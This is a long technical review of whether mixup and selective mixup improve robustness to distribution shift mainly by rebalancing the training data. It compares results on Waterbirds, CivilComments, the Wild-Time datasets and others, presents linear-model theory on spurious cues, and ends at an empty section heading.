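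The comparison also leaves out rebalancing, the method that matters most here. Yao and colleagues measured invariance for ERM, random-pair mixup, LISA and three methods that penalise differences between domains, but not for upweighting or balanced sampling. In the linear model with separate shape and colour measurements, balanced sampling removes all the weight on colour without mixing any examples. A network trained with balanced sampling might score as well as LISA on these tests.

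### How choosing pairs changes the data

In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) challenged the view that the gains from selective mixup come from mixing. They worked out how each pairing rule rebalances the training data and tested whether rebalancing alone could explain the gains.

The simplest case has two classes and one rule, that the two examples must come from different classes. Suppose a fraction p of the dataset belongs to class 1. The first example of each pair is an ordinary random draw, so it belongs to class 1 with probability p. Its partner belongs to class 1 exactly when the first example belongs to class 0, which has probability 1 − p. The share of class 1 over both positions is therefore

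[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 1/2

whatever p is. Every pair has one example from each class, so the rule has the same effect on class proportions as class-balanced resampling, a standard remedy for unbalanced data.

With more classes the effect is weaker. Theorem 3.1 of Teney and colleagues holds that the class distribution over both positions has at least as much *entropy* as the original distribution. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes, and it is highest when all classes are equally common. The proof assumes that the partner's class is an even draw from the other C − 1 classes, so that class i makes up (1 − pᵢ)/(C − 1) of the partners. Averaging this with pᵢ gives a share qᵢ that satisfies

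qᵢ − 1/C = (C − 2) / (2(C − 1)) · (pᵢ − 1/C)

The factor on the right is 0 for two classes, 1/4 for three, and just under 1/2 for many. So the new distribution is always more than halfway to an even one, and moving towards the even distribution can't lower the entropy.

How much the rule rebalances the classes depends on how partners are chosen. Suppose three classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. If each partner is equally likely to come from either of the other two classes, the shares become 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%. If partners come from the other classes in proportion to their size, the correction is smaller, and the shares become about 46%, 39% and 15%. With many small classes and proportional draws, the shares stay almost the same.

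A rule that only pairs examples from different domains evens out the domains in the same way. LISA's rules combine a condition on the class with one on the domain, and their effect on Waterbirds can be calculated from the four group sizes. The shares below are within two percentage points of those Teney and colleagues measured.

| Rule for the partner | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
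| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No partner (ERM) | 73% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| Different class | 48% | 2% | 3% | 47% |
| Different background | 49% | 7% | 1% | 43% |
| Same class, different background | 38% | 38% | 12% | 12% |
| Same background, different class | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% |
| Equal groups, no pairing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Requiring only that paired images differ in class makes the two kinds of bird equally common, but the background still predicts the bird about 95% of the time. Both of LISA's rules break that link before any images are blended, as they did in the linear model. The 56 waterbirds on land, 1% of the dataset, supply 12% or 37% of the training examples, depending on the rule.

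### Using the pairs without blending them

To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues introduced a control called *selective sampling*. It picks pairs by the same rule as selective mixup, but puts both examples into the batch unblended and drops half of the batch at random to keep its size the same. Any difference between its results and ERM's must come from the changed proportions, while blending accounts for any difference from selective mixup.

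They ran this control on five datasets where earlier work had reported gains from selective mixup, usually with nine runs per method. Two were Waterbirds and CivilComments. The other three came from the Wild-Time benchmark, whose domains are time periods: Yearbook (school portraits, classified by gender), arXiv (preprint titles, sorted into 172 subject categories) and MIMIC-Readmission (hospital records, used to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days).

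On Waterbirds, random-pair mixup did worse than ERM, as Yao and colleagues had also found. The best pairing rule matched examples with the same background but different classes, and it performed about as well as resampling the four groups equally, but no better. The rules ranked in a similar order with and without blending the paired examples. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling accounts for the entire gain from the best form of selective mixup on this dataset.

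**CivilComments.** The same rule was again clearly the best form of selective mixup, but it worked even better without the mixing. None of the many combinations tested beat equal sampling of the groups. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists CivilComments among the datasets on which mixing helps. This is probably a mistake, since the appendix sentence that supports it appears in the discussion of MIMIC-Readmission.

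**arXiv.** Resampling and blending both helped here. Every pairing rule improved on ERM even without blending, and so did random-pair mixup. Blending added a roughly constant amount of accuracy on top of resampling. Much of the resampling effect seems to come from matching the test set's class proportions, since methods did better when their training proportions were closer to the test set's. Teney and colleagues checked this by training a model on data resampled to the test proportions, which a real application couldn't do, and its accuracy fit the same trend. Sampling all 172 classes equally overshot those proportions and did very badly. The differences are all small, with most methods between 41% and 43% on the worst time period.

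In **MIMIC-Readmission**, the larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. Random-pair mixup did slightly better than ERM, and class-balanced resampling also helped. Pairing examples across classes without blending them did as well as resampling, and blending them did slightly better. The best results came from combining class-balanced resampling with random partners, which brought the larger class's share to 64.3%, close to its share of the test data. With that combination, blending the pairs made almost no difference.

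The best result for mixing is on Yearbook. Without blending, only rules that required different classes improved on ERM, as expected if resampling explains the benefit. With blending, those rules no longer helped, and pairing within the same class did significantly better than ERM. Same-class pairing doesn't change the class proportions, so resampling can't explain the gain. Combining class-balanced sampling with same-class mixup gave the highest accuracy.

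The Yearbook gain shows that same-class blending can help, but not that it cancels a domain cue. The successful rule paired examples of the same class regardless of time period. In Teney and colleagues' ranking of methods, same-class pairs from a single period also appear to do at least as well as those from different periods. If the gain came from cancelling period-specific features, pairs from different periods should have done better.

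### When the test data are less balanced

Rebalancing helps on these datasets because their test data are more balanced than their training data. Teney and colleagues call this a "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five datasets. In the three Wild-Time datasets, the class proportions happen to drift towards equality over the years. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, measuring worst-group accuracy has the same effect because it gives a small group as much importance as a large one.

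This suggests that selective mixup should do harm when the test data are less balanced than the training data, because making the training data more even would move them further from the test data. Teney and colleagues tested this by swapping the training and test sets of Yearbook, which originally trains on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and tests on those from 1970 to 2010. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original version reduced it on the reversed one.

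It is a good test, because the resampling account predicted the result and the cancellation account gives no reason to expect it. It is unclear whether the reversal also turned the gain from same-class mixup into a loss. If it did, a change in class proportions can't be the reason, because same-class mixup doesn't change them. Some other difference between early and late portraits would have to be involved.

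The original Yearbook provides a second piece of evidence. Teney and colleagues measured how close each pairing rule brought the training classes and images to those of each test period. In most periods, accuracy was higher when the two were closer. The relation was reversed in the first two test periods, but their class proportions are even less balanced than the training average, so this exception also fits the explanation.

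Teney and colleagues made more modest claims in the published version of their paper than in the preprint. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that resampling explains "much of the improvements" in earlier work and called it "the main driver". In the version published at ICML in 2024, they wrote in the abstract that it explains "some of the improvements", and in the body they called it "a cause". They also moved the reversed Yearbook test from the appendix to the main text. In both versions, they claimed that resampling partly or fully explains the gains on all five datasets, which is the claim the experiments support best.

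Teney and colleagues note several limits of their study. They studied only the basic form of selective mixup that LISA uses, and tested it on five datasets. Many related methods add further terms to the loss, and nobody has worked out how these interact with resampling. The theory mostly concerns labels, because they find it unclear what "more uniform" should mean for images or text. They also suspect that many of the published gains are accidents of how researchers built the benchmarks.

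### Weighing the two studies

In both studies, rebalancing produces most of the gain on Waterbirds, and random-pair mixup does worse than ERM there. The studies differ on whether LISA beats the best rebalanced baseline. In Yao and colleagues' tables, it leads by 1.5 points on Colored MNIST, 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. Teney and colleagues found no lead on Waterbirds and a deficit on CivilComments.

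When differences are this small, experimental details matter a lot. Teney and colleagues reran every method in a single code base because published results for the same method and dataset varied considerably. They also found unexplained constants in LISA's published code, and repeated requests to the people who wrote the code they examined did not resolve the problems. They used nine runs where Yao and colleagues used three, which also counts in their favour.

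Their set-up also had weaknesses. They tuned the training settings for ERM and reused them for all the other methods, which could put blending at a disadvantage if it needs longer training or less regularisation. Their main Waterbirds results come from a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, which is close to the linear model where blending has no advantage over balanced sampling. They report similar results after training the whole network, but for only a few of the methods. On CivilComments they used a very small, two-layer language model and ran the fully trained version only once.

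A fairer contest would tune each method separately. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, did this for 18 training methods, on six text datasets in which the source of a text predicts its label. They built training sets in which positive labels were four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the relation at test time. For each method and dataset they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on validation data, and repeated the training five times with a pretrained language model, BERT. Upsampling, the counterpart of downsampling, repeats examples from the rare groups. Worst-group accuracies under the reversed relation were:

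| Dataset | ERM | Random-pair mixup | Upsampling | Downsampling | LISA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAC (drug use in clinical notes) | 83% | 84% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| MIMIC-Location (deaths in hospital) | 37% | 37% | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| HateSpeech | 51% | 52% | 58% | 61% | 56% |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench (deaths in hospital) | 28% | 29% | 46% | 51% | 47% |
| MultiNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 36% | 36% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
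| CivilComments | 51% | 53% | 67% | 72% | 67% |

LISA beats ERM on every dataset, often by a wide margin. But downsampling beats LISA by four or five points on four datasets and matches it on SHAC. LISA leads only on MultiNLI, by one point. Random-pair mixup stays within two points of ERM throughout, so mixing without rebalancing had almost no effect here. Tan and colleagues credit LISA's good results to its built-in balanced sampling, and cite Teney and colleagues, who suspected the same.

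Downsampling's success is striking because it keeps only 40% of the training examples when both sources have a four-to-one imbalance. Blending was supposed to make better use of the rare groups than downsampling does.

This comparison greatly weakens what looked like the best evidence for cancellation, the 3.3 points on CivilComments. It isn't an exact replication, since Tan and colleagues used one demographic attribute instead of eight and set the strength of the correlation themselves. They also tested only two sources, two labels and one direction of shift. In their search, the best share of same-domain pairs for LISA ranged from near zero on one dataset to near one on another, so neither pairing rule proved better for text.

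### When nobody has labelled the groups

All these rebalancing methods need to know which group each training example belongs to, and often nobody has recorded this. An algorithm can guess the groups so that they can be oversampled, but some researchers have proposed same-class mixing as an alternative. Their results are relevant here because they compare mixing directly with oversampling.

*Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2021) first trains a model briefly and notes which examples it gets wrong. These tend to come from the rare groups, because the model learns the spurious cue early. The method then blends each of these difficult examples with an easier one from the same class. The paper compares this with Just Train Twice, which finds difficult examples in the same way but then shows them to the model many more times.

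When both methods used the same guessed groups, blending and oversampling reached worst-group accuracies of 87.5% and 86.7% on Waterbirds, 83.3% and 81.1% on CelebA, and 72.5% and 72.6% on MultiNLI. When Giannone and colleagues replaced the guesses with the true rare groups, blending scored 86.1% against 75.9% on Waterbirds and 85.6% against 57.2% on CelebA. They explain that the oversampling method can repeat the rare examples far too often in that setting. The wide gap therefore reflects poorly calibrated oversampling. Plain upweighting with the true groups reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA in experiments by Yao and colleagues.

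In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone and colleagues first drew the mixing weights evenly between 0 and 1 and found that blending did worse than oversampling. Blending became competitive on the two image datasets once they skewed the weights towards the rare examples for half of the training. If the benefit came from averaging two domain cues, the even weights should have worked well, since they give both cues equal weight on average. Favouring the rare examples is a way to rebalance the data.

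They also tried same-class mixing without the first stage, pairing examples from arbitrary groups, and its worst-group accuracy was much lower. This is expected under either explanation, because most same-class pairs then come from the common group, so the blends neither mix the cues nor change the proportions. In the linear model, too, mixing pairs with the same label and any colours gave the same classifier as ERM.

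SelecMix, a 2022 method for biased training data that Teney helped develop, also uses pairs that share a class but differ in the biasing attribute, or share the attribute but differ in class. Teney and colleagues include it among the methods whose modified losses they did not test, so it is unclear how much of its benefit comes from resampling.

A more recent method for language tasks, from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis and colleagues, 2025), blends the internal representation of each common example with that of a rare example from the same class. The rare example's share is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the common example always dominates. According to Tan and colleagues, the method consistently improved results on rare groups across three types of language model. Korakakis and colleagues give an explanation that sounds a lot like rebalancing.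 They suggest that the method works by making the features of rare examples more prevalent, which leads to "a more uniform distribution of examples".

Suppose 5% of a class consists of rare examples, which are left unchanged, while every common example is blended with a rare one that contributes 25% of the mixture on average. Rare examples then supply 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%, of the training input for that class. Drawing unblended rare examples 29% of the time would give the same proportions, so comparing the two methods would show how much blending adds beyond rebalancing.

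## When mixup makes a model rely more on a spurious cue

In least squares, a linear model trained with random-pair mixup relies on colour exactly as much as one trained with ERM. But most classifiers use the logistic loss or its multiclass version, and mixup can do harm there. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved that mixup can make a linear classifier learn only a spurious cue and ignore a feature that separates the classes better. They proved the same for *label smoothing*, a common technique that moves part of each label to the other classes, for example by changing a 1 to 0.9.

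### Two features and two theorems

The two classes have the labels +1 and −1. Multiplying every input by its label makes the examples of both classes point the same way, so the remaining variation is within a class. After this step, a *low-variance feature* hardly changes from one example to the next, and a *high-variance feature* changes a lot. Chidambaram and Ge suggest a simple picture of a spurious correlation, in which the low-variance feature is a fixed background and the high-variance feature is the photographed object.

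Their Theorem 3.3 concerns the ordinary logistic loss with *weight decay*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It assumes that the high-variance feature separates the classes better, in a strong sense. For every direction within the low-variance feature, some direction within the high-variance feature must put every example further on the correct side. The best weight vector w then has at least half of its squared length on the high-variance part, w_H:

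‖w_H‖² ≥ ½‖w‖²

The same holds for the *max-margin* classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest example. Gradient descent without weight decay approaches this classifier on separable data.

Theorem 3.7 concerns random-pair mixup, with any symmetric distribution of λ that doesn't reduce it to ERM. It assumes that the low-variance feature has some average relation to the label, and that the high-variance feature varies by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Every weight vector that minimises the mixup loss then satisfies

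‖w_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

where Σ_L is the within-class covariance of the low-variance feature, measured as above. As the cue becomes constant within each class, the weight on the other feature shrinks to zero, however well that feature separates the classes. Label smoothing has the same bound.

### How soft labels change the best score

An invented example shows where the difference comes from. The cue is always 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1. The shape measurement has the same sign as the class, but its size is 1 for half of the examples and 3 for the other half. Both features classify every example correctly, but shape does so by a much wider margin.

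With hard labels, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the model's score multiplied by the label. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so when a shape weight of 3 gives scores of 3 and 9, the gap between them does no harm. Only weight decay limits the weights, and it discourages relying on the cue. The cue is at least ten times smaller than the shape measurement, so it needs a weight at least ten times larger to change the score as much.

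With a soft label of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a score of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and rises on either side. A cue weight of 22 gives every example that score. No weight on shape alone can do this, because shape scores always differ by a factor of three. Adding any weight on shape to the cue spreads the scores around 2.2 and raises the loss, so the best shape weight is zero. The lowest loss is 0.38 with shape alone and 0.33 with the cue alone.

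When mixup blends a class +1 example, with share λ, and a class −1 example, it softens the label by blending it too. The cue in the blend is 0.1(2λ − 1), whichever two examples went in. The shape measurement averages 2(2λ − 1), which is twenty times the cue, but it varies from pair to pair. The same factor of twenty holds when both examples come from one class. The cue can therefore add as much to the score as shape does on average, without the scatter. Because the loss curve bends upwards, scatter raises the average loss, so the best shape weight is again zero.

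| Training | Weight on shape | Weight on cue | Accuracy if the cue reverses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic loss, weight decay of 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 100% |
| Logistic loss, label smoothing to 0.9 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| Logistic loss, random-pair mixup with Beta(2, 2) | 0 | 35 | 0% |
| Squared loss, with or without random-pair mixup | 0 | 10 | 0% |

This cue has no variance, and the effect of weaker cues is less clear. If a colour coded as ±1 matches the label in a fraction q of the examples, its variance in this sense is 4q(1 − q). That is 0 for a perfect cue, 0.19 for a 95% match (roughly the strength of the background cue in Waterbirds), and 0.64 for an 80% match (as in Colored MNIST). The theorem's bound contains an unspecified constant, so we can't tell from it whether 0.19 is small enough to matter. The theorem is mainly about cues that almost every example of a class carries.

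The theorem also applies to any steady feature, spurious or not. If the object looks much the same in every picture while the background changes, mixup should push the model towards the object. Random-pair mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but real forests and lakes vary a lot between photographs, so this mechanism may not explain the drop.

For nonlinear models, Chidambaram and Ge have a weaker result. Let g be any model that outputs class probabilities. Then, for some constant C > 0,

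L(g) ≥ L* + C · V(g)

where L(g) is the model's mixup loss and L* is the lowest possible mixup loss. V(g) is the variance of the model's outputs among blends with the same two classes and the same λ, averaged over all such combinations. A model can therefore only approach the minimum if its predictions hardly vary among such blends. A model that uses a constant cue meets this condition easily. But so might a large network that recognised both digits in a blend and estimated their shares. The bound restricts the outputs and leaves open which features produce them. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that it doesn't describe how training proceeds.

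### One altered pixel and ten faint colours

The linear theory was tested on two pairs of classes: aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images), and apples and aquarium fish from CIFAR-100 (1,000). After the images were standardised, only the red value of the top-left pixel was changed in each training image, to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The test images kept their original pixel.

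They then trained logistic regression models for 100 passes through the data, with 20 settings of each method and five runs per setting. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 0.1, label smoothing from 0 to 0.75, and the α of mixup's Beta(α, α) distribution from 0 to 8, which covers the values people use in practice. The paper gives the error rates only as plots. Test error was high for mixup and label smoothing at every setting, and much lower for weight decay at every setting above zero. A second set of plots, comparing the weight on the altered pixel with the other weights, showed that the mixup and label smoothing models had learned to use just that pixel.

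This test is severe because a pixel's natural value in standardised images is typically around 1 in size, ten times the planted value. If a model puts a large weight on that pixel, its output shifts by a large and nearly meaningless amount on every test image. Even partial reliance on the cue would hurt performance a lot.

The range for mixup starts at α = 0, which is plain ERM, and Chidambaram and Ge describe the error as high for all settings. Plain ERM therefore seems to have failed too, at least within 100 passes. If so, the experiment shows that weight decay stops the model from relying on the pixel and mixup doesn't, but it is weaker evidence that mixup causes that reliance.

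The second experiment used all ten MNIST digits and a more natural cue. Each digit class had its own background colour, with red, green and blue values of at most 16, so a person can hardly tell the colours apart. At test time, the classes swapped colours. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. As in the first experiment, error was high throughout for mixup and label smoothing, and much lower for every positive amount of weight decay.

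Chidambaram and Ge point out that weight decay's success depended on the colours being faint, whereas mixup's failure did not. Weight decay works here because the digits are brighter than the backgrounds and so can change the score with smaller weights. It does not identify which feature is spurious, and with bright backgrounds it could easily lead the model to rely on the wrong one.

They also varied the three methods separately, although many people train with mixup and weight decay together. In the invented example above, if weight decay were added to mixup, the model would have to rely partly on the shape measurement again. A cue weight of 35 would add ½ × 0.01 × 35² ≈ 6.1 to the loss, while a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69.

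### Why squared loss showed no harm

These results are consistent with the least-squares calculation, where random pairs changed nothing. Squared loss penalises a score that overshoots its target, even when the label is hard, so it already favours features that vary little. In the example (last row of the table), ERM with squared loss puts a weight of 10 on the cue, ignores shape and predicts every label exactly. Mixup finds the same solution, so it does no further harm.

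Adding weight decay to squared loss reverses the effect. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) shows that mixup samples shrink the data term relative to the penalty on the weights. For Beta(2, 2), the data term is multiplied by 0.6, so the penalty counts 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as much. A stronger penalty makes the model rely less on a small cue. If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the cue in the example supplies about 20% of the average score under ERM and 13% under mixup.

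Even in linear models, mixing random pairs of examples can increase a model's reliance on a spurious cue, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on the loss, the penalty and the relative size of the features.

### When every example of a class carries the cue

Both of Chidambaram and Ge's experiments also violate a premise of selective mixup. In the coloured digits, each digit has its own background colour, so only ten of the 100 possible digit-colour groups contain any images. No pair of images satisfies either of LISA's rules, because no two images of the same digit differ in background and no two different digits share one. Blending two 3s gives another 3 on the same background.

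Resampling fails for the same reason, since no weight can enlarge an empty group. The training data contain nothing to show whether the label depends on the digit or the colour. That information has to come from outside the data, such as from the loss, a penalty or someone's knowledge that colour is irrelevant. The argument that spurious cues cancel therefore depends on *counterexamples*, training examples whose cue points to the wrong class.

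Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird, including 56 waterbirds on land. That is enough for the pairing rules to work, but only with heavy reuse of the rarest images. If every training image serves once as the first member of a same-label, cross-domain pair, each of the 56 appears about 20 times, compared with once under ERM. With equal draws from all four groups, as in LISA's experiments, each appears about 43 times.

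Mixup blends these 56 pictures of waterbirds on land with different images in different proportions, which may make them harder to memorise. But it can't add information that the pictures lack. If most of them showed the same kind of forest, the model could learn to treat that forest as an exception and keep using water as a cue everywhere else.

The linear theory doesn't capture this problem because it assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, same-label mixing works equally well whether the rare groups make up a fifth of the data or a millionth, and becomes impossible only when they are missing entirely. With real data, the method should become less reliable long before that point, because it depends on fewer and fewer pictures from those groups.

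Same-label mixing may not reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue, even when the training set has many counterexamples. Same-label blends keep their hard labels, so they avoid the soft-label problem. But if a linear model can separate all the training images, its score for a blend is a weighted average of the two parents' scores. A model that classifies every original correctly by a certain margin therefore does the same for every same-label blend. Because λ can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, some blends are nearly identical to the originals and impose the same constraints. Same-label mixing therefore has the same max-margin classifier as ERM, so it relies on the cue just as much.

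Resampling doesn't change that classifier either, because the classifier depends on which examples are present, not how often they appear. Both methods can help a linear model on separable data only if training stops before the model reaches this limit, or if weight decay keeps the model from reaching it. Any gain therefore depends partly on the training settings, which may be one reason published comparisons of such methods disagree.

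### Theories in mixup's favour

Several theories explain why mixup often improves ordinary test accuracy. None of them contradicts Chidambaram and Ge, and most have little to do with new domains.

*On Mixup Regularization* splits random-pair mixup into two steps. The first moves every input and label towards the training-set average, and the second adds random noise to both. With Beta(2, 2), the first step shrinks distances from the average to 69% of their original size. With two equally common classes, this turns a label of 1 into 0.84, so mixup includes fairly strong label smoothing. The noise discourages steep changes in the model's output.

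The paper notes that this theory covers only test data from the training distribution, but its experiments also test corrupted images. If training shrinks the inputs, test images should be shrunk in the same way. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this correction raised accuracy from 77.7% to 77.8%. On artificially corrupted ImageNet images, it lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 47.2%. In similar tests on the CIFAR datasets, the correction did worse relative to plain mixup as the corruption grew stronger. These differences are small, but they suggest that the theory becomes less reliable as the test data differ more from the training data.

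A second account of mixup as regularisation comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*. For logistic regression and related linear models, they showed that mixup approximately adds a penalty proportional to

wᵀΣ̂w

where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. This is the variance of the model's scores over the training set. Weight decay penalises the size of the weights instead, and the invented example shows how much that matters. To produce an average score of 1 for the correct class, the model needs a weight of 10 on the cue or 0.5 on shape. The squared weights are 100 and 0.25, so weight decay strongly favours shape. The variances of the scores are 1 and 1.25, so mixup's penalty favours the cue.

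Zhang, Deng and colleagues used this penalty to prove a tighter bound on the gap between training and test loss. The bound depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, which can be much smaller than the number of features. It assumes that the test data come from the training distribution, so it gives no reason to drop a cue that holds throughout that distribution.

The same paper shows that training with mixup limits the damage from small, deliberate changes to the input. A model can have this protection and still depend on one pixel, because the size of the change it protects against depends on the angle between the model's weights and the image. For a model with all its weight on the altered CIFAR pixel, and with Beta(2, 2), the guarantee covers changes of length 0.04 at most, in images of length about 55, but moving that pixel by 0.2 is enough to turn one class's cue into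 the other's.

Other theories concern which features a network learns. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies data in which each class has two features, either of which is enough to recognise it. A small convolutional network trained with ERM can learn only one of the two for almost all classes, while the same network trained with a particular form of mixup learns both for every class. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour on image benchmarks modified to have several features per class.

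Learning both features could help in a new domain, because the model can still use one if the other disappears. But the theorem assumes that both features are valid signs of the class, and it doesn't cover a change of domain. If one of them were a spurious cue, a model that learned both would still rely partly on it.

*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) makes the related argument that mixup lets a network learn rare features, which appear in only a small share of the data, and that most of this benefit comes early in training. If mixup is then switched off, the network keeps the rare features and learns the common ones faster. These rare features are useful for the training task, so the result doesn't establish transfer to new domains. It applies to Waterbirds only by analogy, because a waterbird on land is a rare combination of features that are each common on their own.

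Chidambaram and Ge explain how their negative result fits with both of these. Mixup can lead a model to learn several features when using them together makes its predictions less variable. Averaging two independent, equally noisy features halves the variance, so learning both helps. If a cue has no variance, adding a second feature can't reduce it. In the work on rare features, the common and rare features are both constant within a class, and the variation comes from separate noise.

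More recent analyses have mostly used data from a single distribution. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, distinguish two effects of altering training images. Removing part of an image, as cropping does, makes a network learn both features of a class where ordinary training would learn only one. Mixing in another image weakens the original features and adds noise, so the network learns features that withstand noise better. They attribute only the second effect to mixup, and their test images come from the same two kinds of data as the training images. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, blend the model's predictions for two inputs instead of the inputs themselves, aiming to make its uncertainty estimates more accurate.

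*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) studies mixup in training a small model to imitate a larger one. Mixup made the small model more accurate and far less overconfident. The paper also examines robustness to unfamiliar data, but it focuses mainly on what passes from the larger model to the smaller one.

The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues does deal directly with changed domains. Alongside its theory, it includes an MNIST experiment in which a bright corner marker agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 15% at test. As in Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

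With different digit images in each of the four training domains, ERM had a test AUC of 0.22, and mixup continued to respond strongly to the marker at every Beta setting tested. A method that penalises differences in loss between domains cut the response to the marker to 9% of ERM's and raised the AUC to 0.55. When all four domains contained the same digit images, that method's AUC was 0.74. The experiment did not include a same-label mixing rule. Such a rule would have had plenty of counterexamples to use, since about 15% of the training images contradicted the marker, but it would have had to pair images by marker because each domain contained images with and without it.

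## Where to mix: pixels, patches, hidden features and image style

In the linear model, a domain cue is a number, so averaging two cues gives a value between them. Cues in real data are rarely that simple. A background is itself a picture, and a drawing style affects every line of an image. For such cues, researchers have tried blending patches, hidden features or measures of image style instead of whole images.

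### Which cues average out in pixels

Suppose each image is the sum of an object s and a domain cue c. A blend of two images is then

x̃ = [λs₁ + (1 − λ)s₂] + [λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂]

The cancellation argument fits best when the cue is an overall tint that adds the same amount of red to every pixel. Both c₁ and c₂ are then uniform across the image, as is their weighted sum, so the blend has a single tint between the two originals.

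When two coloured digits are mixed pixel by pixel, their colours blend only where the strokes overlap, because only the ink is coloured. The average colour of the whole picture lies between those of the two originals, but a feature that detects a green stroke anywhere in the picture will still respond. Similarly, if one hospital's scanner doubles the contrast of its images, each image's contribution to a blend keeps the contrast of its own scanner.

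Superimposing a forest on a lake doesn't produce an intermediate landscape either. Both cues remain, at lower contrast. Trees and waves are different patterns of pixels, so a feature that detects trees responds roughly in proportion to λ, and one that detects waves in proportion to 1 − λ. If every blend contains both, neither cue predicts which bird is in the picture, but the pairing rule alone would achieve that. Superimposing also makes the training images differ from the test images, which have one background at full strength. When λ is drawn from Beta(2, 2), only 5.6% of blends take more than 90% from one parent image.

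A sketch and a photograph are even harder to blend. Let white be 1 and black be 0, so that the sketch is 1 everywhere except on its lines. In an equal blend, a photograph pixel with value p becomes 0.5p + 0.5 away from the lines and 0.5p on them, so the photograph's texture remains at half its original contrast. If both images show dogs, the blend is a pale photograph of one dog with the outline of the other on top. An image halfway between the two styles might instead be a shaded drawing of one dog.

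Averaging raw inputs doesn't make sense for sentences. A language model receives text as a list of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The average of 200 and 400 is 300, but word 300 may be unrelated to either word 200 or word 400.

### Pasting patches and swapping backgrounds

CutMix, a variant from 2019, replaces a rectangle of one image with a patch from another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

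ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

M is a mask with a 1 at every pixel that comes from the first image and a 0 at the others, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is the first image's share of the pixels. No pixel averages two cues, so although the mixed image's average colour still lies between those of the two originals, any feature that covers a small region picks up one cue or the other at full strength. The advantage is that local detail looks natural, unlike in a double exposure.

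The patch can also hide the object. If both images show waterbirds, a rectangle of open water from one may cover the bird in the other. The resulting image has water, no bird and the label "waterbird", so a model trained on it learns the association that the method is meant to remove.

A more deliberate version keeps the object and replaces its background. In *Mix and Reason*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue that changing an image's style isn't enough, because a classifier can still associate an object with its background. Their method estimates where the object is, blurs an image from another domain, enlarges a small crop of it, and uses that crop as the new background while keeping the object's label.

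The method finds the object by adding two heat maps, which show the regions that a class classifier and a domain classifier each rely on. This works only if both classifiers rely mainly on the object. Chen and colleagues found that on most benchmarks even the domain classifier did not focus on the background. On Waterbirds, where the background is the domain and also predicts the label, both maps might highlight the water, in which case the method would keep the cue it should replace.

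They tested the background swap without the other half of their method. On PACS, a common benchmark with 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains (art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches), researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth, and average the four accuracies. The swap raised this average from 79.4% to 82.3%. It also raised accuracy on two other datasets with varied image styles, by 0.8 and 1.2 points. On VLCS, whose four domains are all collections of photographs, it lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 71.8%. It also lowered accuracy by one point on the photograph domain of PACS. Perhaps ordinary backgrounds help a model recognise objects in photographs, so removing them removes useful evidence.

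### Blending hidden features

*Manifold mixup* blends inside the network. Let g_k(x) be the output of layer k for input x. The method picks a layer at random, computes

h̃ = λg_k(x₁) + (1 − λ)g_k(x₂)

and passes h̃ through the remaining layers. It blends the labels in the same proportion. This solves the problem with sentences, because the model has by then turned each word into a vector, and vectors can be averaged. The method of Korakakis and colleagues, which blends common and rare text examples of one class, works on internal representations for this reason.

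The effect of mixing on a domain cue depends on how the chosen layer represents the cue. If one feature runs from "land" to "water", blending a land image with a water image gives a value in between. If the layer has separate features for trees and waves, both stay active in the blend at reduced strength. Nothing in manifold mixup pushes the network towards the first arrangement. When mixing happens at the last hidden layer, the rest of the network is linear, so the earlier algebra applies with features in place of pixels. The covariance between the cue and the label then disappears only if the pairing rule removes it.

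### Removing the domain before mixing

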